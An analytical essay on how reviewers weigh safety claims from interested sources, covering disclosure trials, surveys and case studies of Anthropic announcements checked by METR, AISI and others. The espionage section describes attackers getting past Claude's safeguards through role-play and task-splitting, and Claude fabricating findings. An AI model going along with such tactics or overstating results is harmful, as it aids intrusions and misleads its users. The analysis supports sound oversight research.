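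The main analysis covers the 888 manuscripts that had at least one review of each kind. On a scale from 1 to 5 for overall desirability, reviewers gave an average of 2.70 without the declarations and 2.74 with them (95% confidence interval for the difference: −0.05 to 0.14). Most of these manuscripts had no conflict to declare, but the result was similar for the 319 that did. They averaged 2.85 when reviewers didn't know about the conflict and 2.96 when they did, so knowing about it raised ratings slightly, if it had any effect. The ratings of the methods and of whether the results supported the conclusions didn't fall either. The journal's editors had said earlier that it would take a difference of about 0.4 points to change their minds about a manuscript, and the trial was large enough to detect a difference of that size almost every time.

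In a follow-up survey, 78% of the reviewers who had received the email remembered seeing it, and reviewers of manuscripts with conflicts were more likely to agree that the authors had significant conflicts. Yet of 221 reviewers asked whether the declaration had affected what they wrote, 81% answered "not at all". Reviewers also believed they could correct for a conflict once they knew of it, but in practice they hardly changed anything.

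The result is weaker evidence about company money. Of the 525 manuscripts with declared conflicts, only 115 named a commercial funder, while 140 named a government. A government grant gives reviewers little reason to suspect bias. Among the 115, the average score was 2.85 without the declaration and 2.88 with it, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 0.24 points to a rise of 0.30. John and colleagues acknowledge that their trial was too small to show whether reviewers respond differently to different funders.

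| Trial | Readers | What each reader saw | Knew the study was about funding? | Effect of disclosure (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kesselheim and colleagues | 269 American internists | Three invented abstracts | Yes | Lower ratings of rigour, confidence and willingness to prescribe |
| Buffel du Vaure and colleagues | 354 French general practitioners | One disguised real abstract | No | Confidence −0.4 on a scale of 0 to 10 (−1.3 to 0.4) |
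| Tijdink and colleagues | 395 Dutch psychiatrists | One invented abstract | No | Credibility −0.12 on a scale of 1 to 10 (−0.47 to 0.28) |
| John and colleagues | 838 journal reviewers | Full manuscripts | No, they were reviewing as usual | Desirability +0.11 on a scale of 1 to 5, manuscripts with conflicts only (−0.05 to 0.26) |

### Why the results differ

The internists read three abstracts in a row with three different funders, and they knew that the researchers were studying how funding affected them. These conditions, which the NEJM blog post mentions in passing, may explain much of the result. John and colleagues argue that seeing several disclosures close together makes each one more noticeable than in ordinary reading. Doctors also know that the respectable answer is to distrust industry. In an earlier experiment that disguised its purpose by showing each doctor only one abstract,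 disclosure had no effect on credibility. The French and Dutch trials also showed each doctor one abstract, and neither found a clear effect.

Tijdink and colleagues suggest that some readers may have missed the disclosure, although all seven psychiatrists who tested the abstract beforehand had noticed the funding. They also suggest that readers may have assumed a company was paying, whether or not the abstract said so, since few others would pay for a trial of a new antipsychotic. A disclosure that only confirms what readers already think can't change their ratings much. The French doctors' average confidence was 3.6 out of 10 even when the abstract didn't mention funding, which would fit with their having already guessed that a company was paying.

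In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (2025), the economists Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues asked academic economists and a representative sample of Americans how far they believed the findings of various articles, then revealed a conflict of interest and asked how it changed their belief. Trust fell by 28% on average. But readers who know that many articles have hidden conflicts will already trust every article a little less, so this fall understates the full discount. Using a model that accounts for this and for how common conflicts are in two economics journals, they estimated that readers value a conflicted article 39% less than an identical one without a conflict. If a trial finds that disclosure has no effect, readers may not discount interested sources, or they may already discount every source.

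The length of the text should matter too. A reviewer with a full manuscript can check the sample size, statistics and tables, and so has less reason to rely on the funder as a clue than a doctor who has only an abstract. That would help to explain why the internists marked down company trials and the journal's reviewers did not. It can't be the whole explanation, because the French and Dutch doctors also had only abstracts.

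The trials also differed in whether they asked readers about a paper's quality or about their belief in its conclusion. Peer reviewers surveyed for *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* seemed to treat these as separate questions. Most said that an author's financial tie to the drug's manufacturer made an article less credible, but about two-thirds said they would not change their publication recommendation if they found nothing wrong with the design or statistics. These are self-reports, but they fit what happened at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Barrios and colleagues told participants that every article was of high quality and had passed peer review, then asked only about belief, and found a large fall in it.

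This explanation also doesn't fully account for the French and Dutch doctors, who rated their confidence in the findings and still showed no clear effect. Barrios and colleagues made the conflict hard to miss by revealing it separately and then asking each person to react to it. Their 28% is probably closer to what people think they should do than to what they do when a disclosure is in small print under an abstract.

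How readers use a published paper is a better guide to their beliefs than a survey. Leuz, Malani and colleagues (2023), in *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?*, studied more than 17,000 articles published in seven medical journals between 1988 and 2008. Articles with declared conflicts received over two and a half times as many citations as those with a declaration of no conflicts, but Leuz and colleagues attribute most of this gap to selection, since drug companies prefer to work with the best researchers.

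To get around the selection, they used the stricter disclosure rules that many journals introduced around 2001 and 2002. Some researchers who had declared no conflict in an article published before the rules changed declared one for the first time in a later article. The text of the older article stayed the same, so only what readers knew about its author had changed. Citations to these older articles fell by up to 7% compared with articles by similar authors who never declared a conflict. Leuz and colleagues also looked at a University of Chicago programme in which experts recommend new research to family doctors. Among articles the experts had already shortlisted for quality, those with declared conflicts were 7% to 16.5% less likely to be recommended, according to Barrios and colleagues.

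Citations fell more for less-known researchers than for prominent ones. Fame may therefore protect researchers from suspicion about money as well as bring them credit, which gives some support to people who worry most about prestige. But the comparison wasn't randomised, and researchers who have just acquired a company tie may have changed in other ways that affect citations, such as moving to a different topic.

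Together, the results fit a modest discount better than no discount or a large one. A drop in ratings of about 0.15 standard deviations when company money is disclosed would lie within the confidence intervals of the French and Dutch trials, and of the result for the 115 company-funded manuscripts at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. It would not fit that journal's result for all conflicts combined, but those included many government grants. Effects were large in studies that drew attention to the conflict and small in evidence from ordinary behaviour. Readers seem to apply the discount mostly to how far they trust or use a finding, and much less to how they score the methods, with the internists as the main exception.

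### From drug trials to AI companies

A reviewer who judges a company's report on its own AI model sees the company's name on the first page and knows what the company sells. In the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* trial, the conflict declaration came in a separate email with no names attached. The lack of effect in that trial is therefore a poor reason to expect reviewers of AI companies' reports to ignore those companies' interests.

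The survey of economists by Barrios and colleagues also suggests that readers care less about the size of a payment than about who controls the evidence. Trust fell by 37% if the author had received a consulting fee of $10,000 and by 44% if the fee was $1 million. The researchers infer that readers worry more about authors deceiving themselves than about authors selling their results. But trust fell by 52% when a company supplied private data and kept the right to review the results, and rose by 12% when a company that supplied data had waived that right. An outside evaluator who tests an unreleased AI model usually depends on the company for access, and the company may have a say in what the evaluator publishes. If technical readers think as economists do, such an evaluation would lose much of the credit that its independence should earn. That may be too harsh in some cases, such as when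 the company may remove only security details and the evaluator states what kind of material is missing.

The most eminent economists in the survey still marked down conflicted work, though by less than the public did. Economists were also more lenient about their own specialty. Those who study competition between firms reacted less than financial economists did to an antitrust article by a paid expert witness, and more to an article on trading strategies by a financial consultant. Barrios and colleagues suspect that researchers admit bias in other people more easily than in close colleagues. Machine learning researchers, many of whom have worked at large AI companies or hope to, might similarly be more lenient towards company papers than outsiders would be.

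### Experiments and surveys on AI safety claims

The earliest attempt to test how technical readers react to AI safety arguments from different writers was a 2022 pilot with 28 machine learning researchers, picked at random from those who had published at three leading conferences. All of them went through eight introductions to AI safety in the same order and rated each for how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. They preferred technical pieces by machine learning researchers, such as Jacob Steinhardt's essays, to philosophical ones, such as Joe Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI. Some complained that they wanted to hear from AI researchers.

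That complaint sounds like a preference about sources, but the pilot can't confirm it, because each writer's text was different. The researchers who liked Steinhardt may have liked his standing in their field, his examples or his lack of interest in extinction. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, received similar ratings, so Schulman's employer didn't obviously count against him. With 28 readers and two quite different essays, this is weak evidence.

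Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about 10% of the 1,090 he emailed. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading one of four randomly assigned passages. Three of the passages were an essay by Russell about the difficulty of giving machines the right goals, a warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI. The fourth, meant as a baseline, was a *WIRED* article on preventing misuse of AI that did not discuss extinction.

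Agreement hardly changed after any of the passages, and the four groups did not differ significantly. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. But like the pilot, the survey can't separate Russell's reputation from his argument, because nobody read his words under Aschenbrenner's name. The survey was also small. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, and a comparison of two groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more. In the written objections that Field prints, participants criticize the reasoning, especially the habit of extending a line on a graph into the future, and none mentions who wrote the passage. However, Field selected these comments, and participants may not think it proper to write down a suspicion about an author.

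Differences in participants' prior beliefs were far larger than any effect of the reading. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated 1.57 on average, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The safety group was very small, and most of it came from the fellowship programme in which Field took part. Still, if an experimenter put a lab's name on one group's report and an institute's name on another's, and one group happened to contain more safety researchers, the experimenter could easily mistake this difference in prior beliefs for an effect of the name.

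An experiment from April 2026 varied the source of a claim about AI risk (Zhang 2026, *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*). The participants were 635 Chinese adults from an online panel. Each spent 40 seconds looking at a made-up post on Weibo, a Chinese social network, that described a risk from AI. The post was attributed to one of six sources: an AI system, scientists, a government, an AI company, the traditional media or a popular science commentator. The risk was either visible or invisible, so there were 12 groups of about 53 people. Participants then rated how credible the information was, and the researcher measured their trust in AI and in science before and after they saw the post.

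Zhang's description of the data covers the design but gives no results, and the manuscript it mentions doesn't seem to have come out. If participants believed the AI company's warning less than the scientists', they may have suspected hype, and if they believed it more, they may have treated it as an admission against interest. The posts all described risks, so the experiment can't compare warnings with reassuring claims. The participants were also members of the public, and the social media post they read described no methods for them to assess.

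*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2025 survey in which 1,716 Americans rated AI scientists 2.97 out of 5 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.56 for scientists in general. The gap in competence was about half as large, at 3.65 against 3.91, so people seem to doubt AI scientists' reliability more than their skill. They worried most about unintended consequences of the work. Liberals and conservatives differed by only 0.28 points in their overall view of AI scientists, compared with 0.85 points for scientists in general.

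The survey asked about AI scientists as a group, without separating those at companies from those at universities, so it can't show how much of the distrust comes from commercial interest. It does suggest that the public is inclined to distrust AI safety claims, whoever makes them. Technical reviewers work in the field and may not share that distrust.

A short search found no experiment that showed technical reviewers the same AI safety result under different affiliations, though one may exist. For now, any figure for how much expert reviewers mark down an AI company's safety claims is a guess based on studies of doctors and economists.

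### An experiment that would answer the question

Suppose each reviewer reads one of four versions of a report on whether a new AI model can break into a company's network without help. Every version describes the methods in full and names the same model and developer. The versions differ in who ran the evaluation, either the developer or an independent institute, and in the result. In the alarming result, the model succeeds in most attempts, and in the reassuring one, it fails in nearly all of them.

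Reviewers would rate whether there were enough attempts, whether the comparisons were fair and whether the conclusion follows from the results. They would also state, before and after reading, how probable they think it is that the model can break into such a network. If the evaluator's name changed the ratings of the methods, that would be source bias, but a difference in the probabilities might be reasonable.

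To find out whether the discount is reasonable, the team could ask each reviewer how likely the evaluator would be to publish such a result if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives the change in belief that the reviewer's answers justify. If a reviewer thinks the developer would always publish a reassurance when its model is harmless, and would do so half the time when the model is harmful, the reassurance should double the reviewer's odds that the model is harmless. A reviewer who holds those beliefs and treats the reassurance as worthless has discounted it too much.

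Both results are necessary because reviewers who see the developer's name might believe it less when it says its model is harmless and more when it says its model is dangerous. If the two effects were equal in size, an experiment that averaged them would show no effect from the name.

The number of reviewers follows from the smallest effect worth detecting. For two groups, the usual formula is:

reviewers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

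Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to the conventional 5% risk of a false positive, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, the formula gives about 175 reviewers per group, or 350 to compare the two names on a single result. Testing them separately on the alarming and the reassuring result takes 700. Showing that the name's effect differs between the two results by 0.3 standard deviations takes about 1,400. If the name lowered belief in the reassuring result by 0.3 and raised belief in the alarming one by 0.3, the effects would differ by 0.6, and about 350 reviewers in total would be enough to detect this.

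A leading lab's fame could hide the effect of its interest in the result. A third set of copies, crediting the evaluation to a small, little-known company that also built the model, would help separate the two effects. A set with no evaluator's name would show whether the lab's name lowers belief or the institute's raises it, which the Yale experiment with Oppenheimer and *Pravda* could not show. Each added set needs 175 more reviewers for every result the team tests it on.

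The medical trials also show that reviewers should not know the study is about affiliation, and that each should see only one report. *Prior and Prejudice* (2020) describes a way to arrange this. It tested whether machine learning reviewers are harsher on a paper when told that another conference has rejected it. The researchers recruited 187 people for an experiment on selecting reviewers for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The selection was real, and they added the test of the resubmission label to it. They used 19 papers, each with at least eight reviewers, so the result did not depend on one manuscript. An AI safety version would also do better with several reports than with one.

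False labels are a problem because a reviewer who believes that a real institute found a model dangerous may repeat the finding. The finance experiment avoided them because Smith and Inoua really had written the paper together. An unpublished report that a lab and an outside evaluator had produced together would also avoid them. But only one of the two results could be genuine, and the team would afterwards have to tell reviewers who saw the other version that its numbers were invented.

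Recruiting enough people for the experiment looks feasible. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes how the organisers of ICML 2026 randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers to a strict or a permissive policy on using AI in their reviews, then compared the two groups' reviews of the same papers. Finding reviewers who know enough about AI safety to judge an evaluation report would be harder, because they make up a small part of any such conference. With 175 reviewers per group, an estimate of zero difference would have a confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.2 standard deviations. That would rule out a markdown of 0.3, but not one of 0.15, the size that would fit most of the medical evidence.

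## How disputed AI safety claims fared when outsiders checked them

Swapping the names on a report can measure how much reviewers discount an AI company's claims, but not whether the company deserves it. That requires checking which of the doubted claims held up. Three announcements by Anthropic make this partly possible. Critics thought the company exaggerated the danger in two of them, a 2025 report of an espionage campaign and the 2026 launch of a model with strong hacking skills. In the third, a risk report from August 2026, Anthropic turned out to have been too reassuring about one important number.

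Each announcement made several claims, and checking one often doesn't test the others. The objections also need sorting, because some were about Anthropic's motives or judgement and others were about its evidence.

### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is a thirteen-page account of hacking that the company detected in mid-September 2025. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. The hackers told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked routine.

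Claude then searched for weak points, wrote code to exploit them, tried out stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People picked the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and giving permission.

Anthropic claimed that the campaign took place, that a Chinese state group ran it, and that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It also predicted that the techniques would spread, so that less skilled groups could attempt attacks on this scale.

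When the American senator Chris Murphy called for urgent regulation in response, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told him on X that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun wrote that they were scaring everyone with "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. He implied that the evidence was faulty but didn't name a fault, so his objection was almost entirely to the source.

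LeCun's account of Anthropic's motive fits the report badly. The hackers had used Anthropic's own closed model, and the company had to admit that a simple role-play got past its safeguards. Anthropic doesn't mention open models or ask for new laws in the report. It urges security teams to try AI for defence and mentions that its investigators used Claude extensively, so a wish to sell defensive tools is a more plausible commercial motive. LeCun had an interest as well, since Meta was known for its open models.

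Other sceptics pointed to Amodei's failed prediction, in March 2025, that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. But that was a forecast, and the report mostly described what the company had found in its own logs.

Security researchers had better objections. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that security firms usually release to help others search their own records for the same intruders, so nobody outside could confirm who the attackers were or what they had done. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes specialists who doubted that hackers could get such good results from models other users found unreliable. They also compared the campaign to automated hacking tools that had existed for years.

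The 80% to 90% figure is the weakest part of the report. Anthropic inferred it from the number and speed of the requests and from patterns of activity, but never defined the unit of work. An ordinary network scanner also sends thousands of requests without human help, so a large number of requests is weak evidence of who made the difficult choices. Anthropic also acknowledged that it could see only what happened on Claude, so its estimate of the human share would miss any work the hackers did elsewhere.

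The hackers probably did a good deal of work outside Claude. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. Anthropic noted that the hackers had to check every result carefully, and they probably did some of that checking outside Claude. Anthropic's disclosure of this limitation counts in favour of its honesty, but it also makes the company's estimate of 10% to 20% human effort look low.

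No victim or government agency seems to have published its own report of the campaign, so the claims about what happened and who did it depend on Anthropic's account. Anthropic said it had notified the authorities and the affected organisations, which could have disputed its claims. But hacked organisations rarely want publicity, so their silence is only weak evidence that the claims are true.

Later tests give some indirect evidence about Claude's share of the work. AISI found no model that could take over even its small, weakly defended test network until April 2026. It would be surprising if the Claude models of September 2025 could have run whole intrusions unaided, though real networks can be easier to enter than AISI's and the hackers had built special software around Claude. The test results are consistent with a campaign in which people made the key decisions and most attacks failed,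 but they can't show whether Claude did 80% of the work or 50%.

The prediction that such attacks would spread has held up better. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The Centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. It thought good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

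The researchers who saw nothing new in the methods had a point, and so did Anthropic when it warned that the methods would become easier to use. The Centre's finding about open models also gives people who want to restrict those models actual misuse to cite, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic wrote its report to support restrictions.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from general release, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations to secure their own software. The 80,000 Hours podcast transcript *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that helps to build better AI) mentions thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws that the model found in every major operating system and web browser.

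Finding a software flaw and exploiting it are different skills. A hacker finds a flaw by noticing that a program mishandles some input, and exploits it by building an input that uses the mistake to take control of the machine. Many real flaws never lead to a working attack. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was much better at both skills, that it was too dangerous to release widely at that point, and that giving it to defenders first would make software safer.

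LeCun dismissed the alarm as self-delusion. Unlike his accusation in November, this implied that the people making the claim believed it, but it was still a criticism of them rather than of the claim. Others suspected marketing and recalled that OpenAI had once withheld GPT-2 as too dangerous.

The security startup AISLE took the stretches of code that contained some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased and gave them to small, cheap open models. Several of them spotted the problem too, so Anthropic's Mythos Preview was evidently not the only model that could recognise such a flaw. But the test skipped the hardest part of the search, which is knowing where to look in millions of lines of code. AISLE also had a commercial interest in this result, because it sells AI security tools that don't depend on Anthropic's best model.

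Anthropic's main evidence of Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws came from a test on Firefox flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found. Opus 4.6 turned them into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. The test measured only exploitation, since the flaws were already known, and the results came from the company selling the model.

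In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence. It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but could not establish how much the model had improved the discovery of flaws in practice. The review was not fully independent, because it relied partly on the developer's own measurements.

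AISI's test was closer to an independent check, because the institute built the network and set the conditions itself. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the small test network, which supports Anthropic's claim about exploitation. The network had weak defences, so the result didn't show how the model would do against a well-protected company. Eight months later, OpenAI's newest models took over the much harder Zero Energy network, again with nobody defending it. People had been wrong to dismiss as fantasy the April warning about what such models would soon be able to do.

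It is harder to check whether Anthropic was right to withhold the model. On 9 June it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A sceptic can say that the danger lasted two months, and Anthropic can answer that it needed that time to build the safeguards and let defenders get ahead. Settling this would require knowing how much misuse an earlier release would have caused, which nobody can observe.

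The benefit to defenders has been small so far. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. It counted 217 fixed flaws and 4,866 others that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the 5,083 had been fixed.

The other flaws may be real despite the low figure. Maintainers are often few and busy, and they may have fixed some flaws without the ledger recording it. They may also have judged some reports too minor to act on, and the count doesn't show which explanations apply. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, but that interest hardly matters here because anyone can recount a public ledger.

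The announcement's claim about exploitation was correct, so rejecting all of it because of its source would have been a mistake. But Epoch AI could not confirm as large a gain in finding flaws as the announcement suggested, and VulnCheck could count far fewer repairs.

### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the company's latest models posed little risk of catastrophe. One part concerns how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic's threshold, updated since its previous risk report, was AI that speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring its AI development closely, by the time it reaches that threshold.

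In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with what METR revealed about the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

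The public sentence was technically accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but readers of the 186-page report had no way to learn that the company thought it might already be over the line. That month, thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* called the report a moderately positive surprise "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Anthropic had left out a sentence of doubt and a more exact number. This omission was much milder than what thezvi had in mind, but readers could not have detected it from the public text.

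In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models covered, those of 15 July, posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagreed about the threshold, which it thought they had plausibly crossed by then. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, an Associated Press story, also quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

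### What METR saw and what it could publish

On the same day, METR published a longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. Two Anthropic researchers who specialised in the question met METR's team often, collected data and commented on the analysis. In a few cases Anthropic refused to share information it considered too sensitive. METR did not ask for, or get, direct access to the unreleased models.

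In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR published. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. According to METR's account, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR submitted a report of about 100 pages and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which "would make the risks METR is worried about worse".

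Most of METR's team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is a combined score on many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies among tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

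The philosopher Toby Ord objected to this evidence because Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. 80,000 Hours reports that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast if that jump is counted separately. METR thought that newer, unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris answered that METR had reached its conclusion mainly for other reasons, and that the benchmark scores were only the main part of its reasoning that Anthropic had left in. The public can assess Ord's argument but would need the missing pages to assess Shlegeris's answer.

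Outsiders cannot fully check METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. METR could confidently rule out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, but the rest was a subjective judgement based on evidence that outsiders cannot see. Staff impressions were a poor guide to the company's overall progress. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated that overall progress had doubled in speed. The evaluators also reported that their view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as they received more detail, so they might have reached a different verdict if Anthropic had shown them less.

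Companies give METR access and free use of their models, and almost all its data here came from the company it was assessing. If that dependence had made METR lenient, it would have endorsed the August wording. Like other evaluators, METR could also gain attention from an alarming result. The best reason to believe its central finding is that Anthropic largely agreed, though it had every redacted page and could have disputed the finding. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Soon afterwards, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it had crossed its threshold.

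That filing isn't an admission that the August statement was false. Anthropic based it on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, and there were several months of progress between the July models and the filing. METR's figure of about two is also for October, and METR claimed only that a crossing was plausible for July.

In August, suspicion of the company could have pushed a reader's estimate in either direction. A reader who thought AI companies exaggerate their progress would have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" as a boast and guessed a lower number. Some independent experts were already guessing lower. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies these risks, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, according to thezvi, and he has since said he was seriously wrong. A reader who expected companies to play down risks would have guessed higher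 and come closer to METR's figure. Anthropic did have an interest in understating the speed-up, since crossing the threshold commits it to expensive precautions, but the understatement also fits ordinary caution about an estimate the company thought was too high.

### Why the cases give no rate of error

| Anthropic's claim | Grounds of doubt | Outside check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese state group used Claude against about 30 organisations | No named victims or technical traces | None published, it seems | Unconfirmed |
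| Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work | Undefined measure; Anthropic saw only activity on Claude | AISI tests, indirectly | Unconfirmed, possibly too high |
| Such attacks would spread | Alleged wish for regulation | National Cyber Security Centre | Largely borne out, with familiar methods |
| Mythos Preview exploits flaws much better | Alleged self-delusion or marketing | Epoch AI and AISI | Confirmed |
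| It finds flaws much better | Small models recognised some of the same flaws | Epoch AI | Unclear |
| Glasswing makes software safer | Finding flaws doesn't fix them | VulnCheck | About 4% fixed so far |
| AI speeds up research by less than 2 | Possible omissions from the public version | METR | Understated |
| Risk of catastrophe from the July models is low | Interest in reassurance | METR | METR agrees |

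The last column does not give a reliable error rate for discounting the next Anthropic claim, because the rate depends on how one counts. Four of the eight claims have a fairly clear outcome, and one of those, about the speed of research, was misleading, which gives 25%. Counting every unsettled claim as an error gives five in eight, or 63%. Splitting the espionage report into six claims instead of three would change both figures. Even if the four settled claims were independent draws from everything Anthropic says, one error in four would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 81%, at 95% confidence.

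The three cases also aren't a random sample. People noticed these claims because they were dramatic or because somebody attacked them. Suppose a company makes 100 claims and 10 are wrong. If critics dispute half of the wrong claims and 5% of the right ones, the disputes will cover 5 wrong claims and about 4.5 right ones. Someone who studied only the disputes would conclude that the company is wrong more than half the time, when it is wrong one time in ten. The bias can run the other way if a company lets outsiders check only the claims it is confident about. All three cases come from Anthropic, which gave METR unusual access, and the results may not hold for companies that give less.

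METR's regular reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are better evidence of how safety claims hold up, because METR does them whether or not a claim is publicly disputed. In reviewing the February 2026 report, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and wrote that on the report's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed with the conclusion anyway, because later tests had shown that the model couldn't automate research in key fields. In both February and August, METR upheld Anthropic's overall verdict on risk but rejected part of the case for it.

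These reviews differ in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it made no redactions. A rate that counted this review and the eleven-week study equally would mean little.

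Claims that a risk is low are also hard to score, because most low risks and many fairly high ones don't lead to a disaster. If a model had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, there would still be a 95% chance of a year without one. If the risk were 0.5%, that chance would be 99.5%, which is only about 1.05 times as high. A useful error rate would have to come from claims that outsiders can test directly, drawn at random from everything a company published in a given period, before anyone knew which would become controversial.

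## Review procedures that limit the influence of the source

Nobody knows how often AI companies' safety claims turn out wrong, so reviewers can't know how much to discount them. But a journal, conference or regulator can decide when reviewers learn who made a claim and what they do once they know. The source's name can affect what reviewers read, how they rate the methods and how strongly they believe the conclusion, and most procedures guard against only one or two of these effects.

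### Hiding the authors' names

Double-blind review keeps the source from influencing what reviewers choose to read and how they rate the methods. It also keeps them from considering the source when deciding how much to believe the conclusion, even when the source would have been useful evidence.

ICLR began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018. Sun, Barry Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021), in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, used 5,027 ICLR submissions to see what changed. They divided each year's papers into thirds by how many citations the authors had. Papers in the most-cited third scored significantly lower in 2018 than in 2017, while the other two thirds scored about the same. Between 2018 and 2019, when ICLR hid names in both years, no third's scores changed significantly.

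Hiding names seems to have removed a scoring advantage for famous authors without giving one to unknown authors. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because Sun and colleagues split the papers into thirds only after they had tried an analysis that assumed a steady effect of prestige and found nothing. The lower scores did not significantly change which papers were accepted. By Sun and colleagues' count, ICLR accepted about half of its submissions in those years, and most of the famous authors' papers were good enough to get in without the advantage.

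Reviewers of the same paper disagreed more after ICLR began hiding authors' names in 2018, perhaps because the names had swayed them all in the same direction. Agreement among reviewers is therefore weak evidence that they are right, since people who defer to the same famous name will agree. Papers that ICLR rejected in 2018 also collected fewer citations over two years than those it rejected in 2017, which suggests that it was turning away fewer good papers. Sun and colleagues mention a less welcome explanation, that reviewers who can't see names may be harder on novel ideas, which tend to earn citations late and which famous authors could previously get accepted on their reputation.

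Early randomised trials found less benefit from hiding authors' names. In Rebecca Blank's 1991 experiment at the *American Economic Review*, anonymity hurt authors at mid-ranked universities. Sun and colleagues add that women did slightly better when reviewers couldn't see names, though the difference could be chance, and that foreign authors did worse. People had assumed that reviewers were biased against foreign authors, but a journal that hid names to help them would have hurt them.

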